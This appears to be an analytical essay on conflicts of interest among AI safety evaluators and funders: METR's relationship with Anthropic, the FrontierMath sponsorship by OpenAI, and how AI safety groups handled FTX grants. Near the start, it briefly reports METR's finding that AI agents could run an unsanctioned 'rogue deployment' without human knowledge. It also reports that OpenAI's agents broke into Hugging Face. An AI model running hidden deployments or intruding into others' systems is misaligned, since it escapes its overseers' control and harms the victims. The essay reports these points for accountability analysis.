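METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. On 5 November METR published its review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an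 outside group, very likely METR, had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down.

Readers still can't see what METR left out or softened. Anthropic has also volunteered for more of these reviews than its competitors, which gives METR more chances to criticise it. A proper test would have METR's reviewers judge similar evidence from several companies without knowing which company it came from. That would be hard to arrange because the evidence usually reveals its source.

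The Spanish-language news site Infobae reported that David Sacks had questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. It wrote that there was no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated plan to capture regulators. The ties to staff deserve more attention than Bass's account of the money.

### Friends, access and authority

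*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. This argument is stronger than Bass's because it doesn't require METR to be secretly dependent on Anthropic shares for its funding.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Accountants, Gyges argues, would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and by that standard METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

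METR has long-standing ties to people in AI companies and grantmaking that would remain even if it refused all AI money. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre where METR began, once shared a house with Amodei. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy.

Evaluators can reasonably defend hiring people who have friends at AI companies. Most people who know how to test advanced AI learned it at a few companies and institutes, so an evaluator that hired only strangers would probably do worse work. But friendship matters most when an evaluator has to take a company's word for something, because a reviewer may find it harder to suspect a friend of deception than a stranger. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR conceded that it had assumed good faith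 on many points, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

METR's dependence on access is easier to document. METR labels each of its model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the first label. Those with the second are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models, so METR can test them whether or not the developers like its conclusions. For the four-company study, METR needed unreleased models and private information, and it let the companies approve which non-public evidence it could use.

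Anthropic has far more influence over METR through its control over access than it could have through Tallinn's grants. The same risk applies to OpenAI and Google, so METR might be gentler with every company that gives it access rather than favour one of them.

METR once played down its authority, writing in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots. Politicians have since come to expect more of METR. After Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents in 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar then asked whether Anthropic would hold off on comparable training runs or deployments until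 METR's review, though METR has no power to make it wait.

### The access agreement of October 2026

Anthropic answered part of Gyges's criticism a month later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings, a right it had held over the May review. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

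Anthropic had apparently wanted tighter terms. Reuters reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Information about how a model works may be both a trade secret and essential to judging its risks, so disputes over redactions are likely to continue.

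METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is at that level. Readers who see "independently evaluated" would need to know which level applied.

Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison helps explain METR's access, since bank supervisors also work inside the institutions they examine, but it is misleading about authority. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and the agreement it announced in September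 was for eight weeks.

Anthropic's new criteria for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Neither that rule nor the end of the veto addresses social ties or the fact that six people are examining a company of about 5,300.

Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic the way a regulator can check a bank. The essay goes too far in suggesting that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since a company trying to do that would have had little reason to give up its veto. METR's reports give the public information it would not otherwise have, but governments would be unwise to treat them as a replacement for inspectors with legal powers.

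### Redwood Research and the OpenAI investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the break-in. Redwood was then funding its work with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have a stake in Anthropic.

It is hard to predict whether this conflict would make Redwood's report on OpenAI too harsh or too lenient. A harsh report might send customers to Anthropic and raise the value of the donors' shares, but it might equally scare investors away from AI companies in general, including Anthropic. Redwood also had a reason to be lenient, because OpenAI chose the investigators and could choose others next time.

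The two investigators, METR and Redwood, were also less separate than they looked. Ryan Greenblatt, for years one of Redwood's leading researchers, is on METR's technical staff, and the two organisations worked together on the October test of OpenAI's monitoring. Agreement between them about an incident is weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with different backgrounds and funders.

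Stan claims more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that evaluators' budgets now rise and fall with the value of the companies they evaluate.

### How much an evaluator would lose if AI shares fell

Suppose an evaluator gets half its budget from a foundation that has 40% of its assets in one AI company. If the company's shares lose half their value, the foundation loses 20% of its assets. If the foundation then cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses 10% of its budget.

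The same calculation works for other cases. It multiplies the proportion of the evaluator's budget that comes from the funder by the proportion of the funder's assets invested in the company and by the percentage fall in the company's share price.

| Case | Budget from the funder | Funder's assets in the company | Fall in the shares | Budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
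| The same evaluator, smaller fall | 50% | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| A group that gets 96% of its money from one funder | 96% | 45% | 50% | 22% |
| The same group, with the funder more heavily invested | 96% | 56% | 50% | 27% |
| METR and Tallinn, at the extreme | 4% | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The third and fourth rows use Coefficient's share of Epoch's listed gifts and the highest estimates of Good Ventures' exposure to Anthropic. Both rows overstate the danger somewhat, because Coefficient also advises other donors. The last row assumes that Tallinn owns only Anthropic shares and that they become worthless.

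The second row is the most useful for judging bias. A critical report from an evaluator is very unlikely to halve a company's value, but it might conceivably reduce it by 5% for a while. That would cost this evaluator 1% of its budget, which is a weak reason to soften a finding. Losing the company's cooperation, or annoying a donor who provides half the budget, would be much worse. A collapse in AI shares could force an evaluator to lay off staff, but no evaluator could do much to cause or prevent one.

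A foundation's grants also don't closely follow its assets. A foundation that has promised a three-year grant will normally pay it even if its investments fall, so the fall would mainly affect new grants. It can also protect a favourite programme by cutting others.

Stan's claim is strongest for new grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin also expects Longview Philanthropy to go from $60 million to $350 million, the grantmaker Macroscopic from $30 million to $100 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Their combined giving would rise from $490 million to $1.7 billion, although the bulletin warns that it may count some money twice.

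The OpenAI Foundation's money depends on the value of OpenAI, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. It is unclear how much the other funders' growth depends on AI shares. An evaluator that uses this money to double its staff will be in difficulty if the boom ends. But calling an evaluator a "derivative" overstates its dependence if it would lose a tenth of its budget when the shares lose half their value.

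The calculation leaves out a slower effect. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, compares AI safety groups with an institute that evaluates a drug company's products and depends on the company for money. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute gradually loses the ability to say that a drug doesn't work. The post argues that groups dependent on wealth from Anthropic would likewise find it harder to say that Anthropic should be constrained. Funders could also favour organisations whose work is compatible with Anthropic's survival, so that those organisations grow and others close, without anyone altering a report.

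This is plausible, but hard to test without records of the applicants that funders turned down. A large counterexample is Moskovitz's $10 million gift in early 2026 to MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. Such a halt would presumably damage Anthropic's share price more than any METR report. A donor whose main aim was to protect that price would have let MIRI run out of money.

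### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark involved a simpler conflict, because the customer was an AI company. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the work. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write hundreds of original problems for it, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

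On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Most people learned of the arrangement only in January 2025, when a user of the online forum LessWrong posted about it and said that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, but not systematically, and it had not named the laboratory.

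Epoch had also not disclosed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the answers.

A company with access to a test could raise its score by training a model on the answers, which the verbal agreement ruled out. Without breaking that agreement, it could also try several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, or adjust how long the model thinks until the score improves. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of this with o3, but outsiders had no way to check in December 2024, and most of them didn't know that OpenAI had access to the test.

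Holding back 50 answers lets Epoch compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the rest. If a model scores 40% on problems whose answers the company has seen and 10% on the held-back problems, something is wrong. Small differences are harder to interpret, because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between a set of 50 and a set of 250 for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems. The comparison would catch a company that had trained on the answers much more easily than one that had made modest adjustments.

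When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This didn't prove that OpenAI's December figure was dishonest, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But it did show why an independent group needs to repeat a company's own tests on a benchmark the company paid for.

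Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and it has continued to work with OpenAI. It lists OpenAI as its partner for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data and for a tool that checks answers to a newer set of unsolved problems. Epoch also evaluated a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath in 2026. Google's result is therefore on a benchmark that OpenAI, a direct competitor, helped to create. Readers can now learn this from Epoch's website.

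Other funders have paid for some of the later work. Coefficient gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, two months after the dispute, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of the unsolved problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI-focused investment fund, gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a different benchmark. Such an investor might profit from seeing benchmark results before others do. Epoch's list includes his name and the purpose of his gift, but not whether he received early access.

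Epoch could correct its paper for later readers, but the mathematicians had already handed over their work by the time they learned that OpenAI was the customer. Some might have refused to write the problems, or asked for more money, if they had known. An organisation that relies on outside contributors needs to refuse any contract clause that stops it from telling them who is paying.

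## What AI research organisations did with FTX money

After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, research groups that had taken Sam Bankman-Fried's money that year learned that much of it had probably belonged to his customers. They might also have to repay it, because FTX's estate (the managers and lawyers who took over the bankrupt companies on behalf of their creditors) could try to recover it in what lawyers call a clawback. Some groups still had the money and others had spent nearly all of it, which explains much of the difference in what they did next.

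### Nine months of giving

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's businesses. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's digest of a Reuters report. That is about two a day, whereas Coefficient Giving typically takes one to three months to make a grant. The fund worked this fast partly by using regrantors, as Manifund does.

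By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, as Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported. AI was one of its main interests, along with pandemics and effective altruism itself. (FTX's large stake in Anthropic was an investment, not a gift, so the estate could simply sell it.)

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day. They said that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that it probably could not honour many of its grants.

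The $160 million is therefore the total promised, and FTX paid less. ProPublica, the newsroom that publishes charities' tax returns, had received only the first instalment of a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried family foundation. Some projects at Effective Ventures, a British and American charity group, had already spent money that the FTX Foundation promised but never paid. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the group's American arm after the collapse, calls this an embarrassing mistake in Robinson (2024), *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*.

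### What the recipients did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation and still had most of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set aside the full amount until it could return it responsibly. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had worse prospects of raising more. In 2024, ARC reported that it had returned the grant to FTX's estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

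ARC also had other supporters willing to replace the lost funding. Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC, dated November 2022, was for exactly $1.25 million. The amount may be a coincidence, but the grant looks very much like a replacement for the FTX money.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received more from FTX, $6.5 million between May and September 2022 according to FTX's bankruptcy estate. That was more than the $5.16 million Open Philanthropy gave it that November. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena CAIS for records, saying that CAIS had declined to account for the money voluntarily. A request for records comes before a demand for payment, and lawyers often tell clients in this position to say as little as possible. The request doesn't show what CAIS eventually repaid.

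FTX gave Lightcone Infrastructure about $4 million in 2022. Lightcone runs the online forum LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish, and it spent the money mainly on these forums and on shared offices. By early 2023 it had spent nearly everything. Its head, Oliver Habryka, offered the FTX estate about $700,000, apparently most of Lightcone's reserves. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer and in 2024 filed a complaint for about $5 million, which Habryka said Lightcone would fight. He has described the case at length on the Effective Altruism Forum.

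The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put down for Lightcone on a property purchase. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the deposit was due back to FTX just as everyone there who could have received it was leaving. Habryka says that a title company still held the deposit, that Lightcone never owned it, and that he had tried to put the title company in touch with the FTX estate.

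The complaint also named Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality. A fiscal sponsor may therefore have to repay money even if it did not decide how that money was spent.

The Future Fund listed a $5 million award to Ought, a nonprofit that built an AI research assistant called Elicit. The listing is evidence of what the fund promised, but not of how much it paid or how much Ought returned.

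Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment. It was the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy, and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. In December 2023 it announced in *EV updates* that its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid more than $22.5 million of this (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*), so the British one paid about $4.2 million.

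The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* found that the British charity's trustees had quickly ring-fenced £3.3 million and another $300,000. The National Crime Agency also granted them a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who need to handle funds they suspect are criminal.

A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Effective Ventures kept the gifts it received from Bankman-Fried's companies in 2018 and 2019, about 10% of the total, or roughly $3 million. The settlement was still unusually complete. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which sponsored several AI safety projects, says it returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

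Two organisations had nothing to return because they did not take the grants they were offered. One was Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. The Future Fund offered it $7.5 million, but its director, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees turned the money down after due diligence and other checks. He did not say what they had found. The other was MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government.

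The FTX estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a court-appointed examiner's report quoted in the forum post *FTX examiner report*. That total probably includes money from the charity group Effective Ventures, which would have supplied 38% of it. The $70 million was less than 1% of the roughly $8 billion missing from customers' accounts.

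### Why a gift is easier to claw back than a purchase

Bankruptcy law gives a company's creditors a claim on whatever it owned when it failed. If the company gave property away shortly beforehand, its estate can ask a court to undo the transfer. Under American law, the estate has two main grounds for doing so.

**Actual fraud** means that the debtor made the transfer with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. A typical example is a man who signs his house over to his brother a week before his creditors try to collect. The estate has to prove the debtor's intent, but not that the recipient was complicit.

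**Constructive fraud** doesn't require bad intent. The estate has to show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return, and that it was insolvent at the time or became so because of the transfer. Leaving the business with far too little capital can also be enough, instead of insolvency. Suppose a company owns $8 million and owes $10 million. If it gives $1 million to a laboratory, its creditors in effect pay for the gift, because they have $7 million to share instead of $8 million.

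Under the federal Bankruptcy Code, the estate could seek to recover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, which for FTX meant back to 11 November 2020. It could also use state law, under which the period in Delaware and California is generally four years, back to November 2018. All of the Future Fund's grants fell well within these periods, but some of Effective Ventures' gifts from 2018 and 2019 were too old. For the rest, the estate would have had to prove that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, was already insolvent or cheating its creditors, which is much harder to show for 2018 than for 2022.

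The estate also had a deadline for suing, normally two years after the bankruptcy filing. A recipient that had heard nothing from the estate by mid-November 2024 was probably legally safe.

A recipient's main defence is that it acted in good faith and gave value in return, in which case it can keep the property up to the value it gave. A landlord who rented offices to FTX at a market price would have a good defence, because FTX got the use of the offices. A laboratory may also have acted in good faith, but it gave FTX nothing that a creditor could sell, even if its research benefited the public and it spent the grant exactly as the donor wished.

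In the 1990s, bankruptcy trustees sued churches to recover tithes that members had given before going bankrupt. Congress responded with the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998, which stopped most such suits. The Act protects a gift to a charity of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and a larger gift if the donor regularly gave that much.

This protection is of little use to FTX's recipients. It covers gifts from a "natural person", so gifts from companies don't qualify. It also doesn't block federal claims of actual fraud, and Bankman-Fried's fraud was deliberate. Habryka has argued that Congress should extend the act to companies and foundations. A critic replied on the forum that this change wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the case involved actual fraud, and that any safe harbour large enough to cover FTX's giving would be unreasonable.

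Minnesota shortened its look-back period for charities after many of them faced claims over gifts from Tom Petters, who ran a $3.65 billion fraud. But Lightcone received all its FTX money within about seven months in 2022, so an ordinary reduction would not have helped Lightcone. A period short enough to protect it would also let an owner who expects his company to fail give his creditors' money to his favourite causes.

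A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* asked whether the FTX Foundation had itself filed for bankruptcy. If it had not, a grant might have passed from a bankrupt company to the foundation and then to the laboratory. As a later recipient, the laboratory would have a separate defence. But that defence also requires the laboratory to have given value, so it would usually fail if the grant was a gift.

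### $1 million received, $700,000 spent

Suppose a laboratory received $1 million from an FTX company in March 2022 and had spent $700,000 of it on salaries and rent by the time FTX filed for bankruptcy in November.

The gift was eight months old, so it fell within the two-year federal limit. The estate could claim actual fraud using evidence from Bankman-Fried's trial, but it would have to connect the fraud to the gift. It could also claim constructive fraud if it could show the company was insolvent in March 2022. The laboratory gave nothing in exchange, and the 1998 act doesn't cover gifts from companies, so the estate could demand the full $1 million, and perhaps interest.

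The $700,000 does not change that demand, but it matters because the laboratory may not be able to pay, and an estate gains little from a judgment it cannot collect. The table shows what the laboratory would pay if it settled on the terms that different recipients accepted or proposed.

| Basis for the payment | Laboratory pays | Needed on top of the unspent $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything received in 2022, as Effective Ventures paid | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
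| Everything less costs, at GiveWell's rate of 83% | $833,000 | $533,000 |
| Only what it had not spent | $300,000 | Nothing |
| Lightcone's rejected offer, about 17.5% | $175,000 | Nothing |

GiveWell, which recommends charities working on global poverty, is a useful comparison for organisations that had already spent their FTX grants. It received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed all of it on to other charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, partly to protect the charities it had funded from claims against them. A laboratory with one FTX grant and no reserves could not afford such a repayment.

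Legal fees push both sides towards settling. A commenter on Effective Ventures' announcement said the estate's lawyers charged up to $2,000 an hour, and their junior colleagues $750 to $1,000. Ten hours at the top rate would use up everything the estate could recover from a $20,000 grant, and the estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing. But *FTX examiner report* mentions many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demand letters. A laboratory sued for $1 million could easily spend $200,000 on its defence and still lose.

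### Whether to give all of it back

The simplest argument for returning everything is that the money belonged to FTX's customers. They had deposited it for safekeeping and had not agreed to fund AI research, pandemic vaccines or anything else. A charity that learns it was given a stolen car should return it, even if it has been using the car to deliver food.

It is harder to decide whether a charity should repay FTX money it has already spent, because it no longer has the money to hand back. One of Habryka's critics argued that the charity had at least got something for its cause from the grant, while the victims had got nothing. A charity exists to spend money on its purpose, so repaying a grant from later income leaves it roughly where it would have been if it had done the same work with legitimate money. Employees paid from the grant are in a different position because they gave their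 time in exchange, and very few people think they should return their salaries.

Letting the charities Bankman-Fried favoured keep stolen money once they had spent it could also encourage others to steal. He said he went into finance to give money away, and someone with similar motives might conclude that stealing for a good cause works, provided the charities spend the money quickly.

However, a laboratory that repays money it has already spent has to get it from somebody else. Its next donor might intend to fund AI research but end up compensating cryptocurrency traders. Habryka asked both of Lightcone's largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities. Effective Ventures avoided the problem by paying only with money that had come from FTX or from donors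 who knew about the settlement and supported it, but few small groups have donors willing to fund a settlement.

Repayment can also harm people who had nothing to do with the gift. A laboratory might have to dismiss researchers it hired in good faith, and if it closed, it would be less able to repay anyone.

The customers' losses turned out smaller than people feared in 2022. In October 2024 FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full, Fortune (2024) reported. "In full" meant the value of their accounts in November 2022, as Blockworks' *FTX, Alameda to pay $12.7B in CFTC settlement per court* explains. A customer with one bitcoin on FTX had a claim for just under $17,000, and by October 2024 bitcoin traded above $60,000. ARC had said it might change its mind if customers were unexpectedly made whole, so the repayment could have been a reason to keep the money, but customers who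 had wanted to keep their coins were still a long way from whole.

The case for returning unspent money is very strong, because a laboratory that starts a new project with money it knows was stolen can no longer claim good faith. If the money has already been spent, how much a laboratory should return depends largely on what it can afford. Stanford University, where Bankman-Fried's parents taught law, promised to return about $5.5 million of FTX gifts "in their entirety", according to Fortune (2023), and a university that rich has no good excuse for doing less. A group like Lightcone can reasonably offer what it has left and try to raise more. It shouldn't have to close, but it can't expect FTX's creditors to regard $700,000 as a fair settlement of a $4 million claim.

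Some recipients decided quickly. FTX's new managers said in December 2022 that several had already approached them about returning money, and ProPublica planned to give its grant back, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. Others waited on legal advice. Habryka interviewed bankruptcy lawyers for months while the estate tried to contact him. A lawyer's job is to limit what a client pays rather than to help the client decide what it owes, and nearly all of them told him not to reply yet. He now thinks that advice was "kind of a mistake".

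### What recipients could have known

Recipients could have known that Bankman-Fried was committing fraud, that he was dishonest, or merely that his fortune was risky. Defenders and critics of the recipients often talk past one another because the evidence is different for each.

There is no good evidence that any recipient knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this publicly. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

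The inquiry had obvious limits. The organisation under investigation chose and paid the investigator, and it has not published the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Halperin also praised the "genuine commitment and dedication" of the people he had investigated, which an investigator would do better to avoid. But the trial testimony, from witnesses who had no reason to protect charities, also supports the inquiry's conclusion.

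In March 2023 Time magazine reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leaders of effective altruism about him from 2018, after a group of staff left Alameda. They described him as dishonest and careless about basic business controls. Those warned included the philosopher Will MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who both later worked with the Future Fund. The former colleagues told Time that they had not foreseen a crime on this scale.

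These warnings are hard to assess in hindsight, because many successful founders have angry former colleagues, and a charity that refused money from every such founder would raise little money. But MacAskill and Beckstead had a serious conflict of interest, since they would have had to raise doubts about a man whose money they were helping to give away, partly to their own charity. Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and MacAskill advised it, while both were trustees of Effective Ventures. The Future Fund awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, both projects of Effective Ventures.

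The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and examined this conflict. It found no evidence that the trustees had acted improperly or mismanaged conflicts of interest (Charity Commission, 2024). But it found that the charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts, and that it was not always clear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Both have since left the board.

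Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report and quoted its finding that there was no evidence of "unmanaged conflicts of interest". The quotation is accurate but somewhat generous to the charity, because a charity without a formal process for identifying conflicts would also tend to lack records of how it had managed them. The Commission's inquiry was mainly about the trustees' duties to the charity and its assets, and was not meant to decide whether they should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

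The AI laboratories ARC, CAIS and Ought had no known part in running the foundation, and nothing in Time's account shows that the warnings reached them. They could see that a famous businessman's exchange had raised money from some of the world's best-known investors. Those investors had more access to FTX's accounts than any charity did, and they also missed the fraud.

Before FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures had a policy on vetting donors, but Robinson is unsure how much effort went into it. The organisation now checks everyone likely to give more than $50,000, keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept, and gives more weight to judgments about a donor's character. Robinson thinks even this process would probably have missed the fraud, because the commercial database it uses relies mostly on existing legal cases and published reports. He thinks finding the fraud would have required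 at least a financial audit by experts.

One of Habryka's critics made the related suggestion that a charity's legal protection for a very large gift from a company might depend on whether the company had an acceptable audit. This would give charities a reason to ask for one. Even a five-person laboratory that couldn't audit a cryptocurrency exchange itself could ask whether someone competent had done so.

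Recipients could also have seen the third kind of problem, the risk in the fortune itself, without suspecting a crime. Ben Delo, another cryptocurrency founder who had given to effective altruist causes, was a recent precedent. American prosecutors charged him in October 2020 over weak controls against money laundering at his exchange, BitMEX, and he pleaded guilty in 2022. Kahn reported that a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, now a critic, recounted Delo's case on Twitter after FTX collapsed.

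A charity that took this risk seriously could still have accepted FTX's money. It could have waited for each payment to arrive before spending it, kept a reserve, and avoided hiring people on the basis of a three-year promise. These precautions would have been sensible even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, because cryptocurrency prices could still have fallen. It is fairer to criticise the recipients for not taking them than for failing to uncover a crime that professional investors missed.

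Some people in the movement want a further public investigation. Robinson doubts it would succeed, because the people who know most have legal reasons to stay quiet and would probably talk only in confidence, which would make the findings hard to check. He also puts the cost of the Mintz investigation and related legal work at more than $750,000, excluding staff time. His points are reasonable, but he ran one of the organisations that critics want investigated. An outside funder could pay for a narrower inquiry into who received warnings and what they did about them.

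### Who went on trusting the recipients

Surveys measure what the public thought after FTX better than the behaviour of funders, governments and companies does. That behaviour is evidence of whether institutions that could have ended their ties with the recipients did so.

Nobody seems to have treated ARC's returned FTX grant as a serious mark against its founder, Paul Christiano. In April 2024 the American government appointed him head of AI safety at its new institute for testing AI. METR, which began as ARC's evaluation team, now has funding from the British government and works inside Anthropic.

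CAIS recovered just as quickly. In May 2023, six months after the bankruptcy, it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The estate had not yet requested its subpoena, so the signatories may have known little about the $6.5 million. But in 2025, well after the subpoena request had made news, the data company Scale AI worked with CAIS on Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of AI models.

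In 2023 the team behind Elicit, Ought's main product, moved it from the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, which raised $9 million from investors. This isn't much evidence about trust, because the investors were presumably more interested in the product than in the charity's old donors.

FTX may have harmed the field even though groups like METR and CAIS grew after its bankruptcy. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and demand for people who understood AI risks grew enormously. These groups might have grown even faster without the scandal, but there is no way to observe that. The organisations that survived are also the easiest to follow, and a researcher who lost a promised grant and left the field would not appear in any of these records. ABI counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each.

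Effective Ventures suffered most. Every member of both its boards has left since the collapse, though not all because of FTX, and the boards decided to close the organisation and turn its projects into independent charities. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* shows that the British charity spent £37.5 million in the year to June 2025 and had an income of £12.1 million, which is consistent with a charity handing over its assets.

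The main argument for breaking it up was shared liability. Because all the projects belonged to the same legal entities, an FTX grant to one of them exposed the others to the estate's claim. The shared structure also restricted public comment. In late 2022 staff and board members needed central approval to comment publicly on FTX, on the advice of lawyers who feared that the estate would use their words against the charity. Even a project that had never taken FTX money and wanted to say so publicly had to follow this policy. Robinson concedes that the silence made some people feel ignored or suspect that leaders were hiding something.

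Lightcone had a harder time than the laboratories but stayed open. Jaan Tallinn, already one of its main donors through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also lent it money secured by its conference campus in Berkeley. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025), a fundraising appeal, attributes reduced support from large funders to political constraints, not to doubts about Lightcone's work. An appeal for donations is not a neutral source for this claim, but if the claim is true, Lightcone's more recent difficulties have little to do with FTX.

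FTX's collapse also left the field with fewer large funders. For most of 2022, a safety group that Open Philanthropy turned down, or that disliked Open Philanthropy's views, could apply to the Future Fund. After November, the main remaining options were Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. These funders probably saved some organisations from closing. But the surviving organisations relied on two fortunes that both included early stakes in Anthropic, which later became extremely valuable.

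## Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to AI researchers at MIT

Several officials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein knowing that he was a convicted sex offender, whereas the groups that took FTX's money apparently knew nothing of the fraud. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a minor for prostitution. In July 2019 federal authorities arrested him on sex trafficking charges, and he died in custody a month later, reportedly by suicide.

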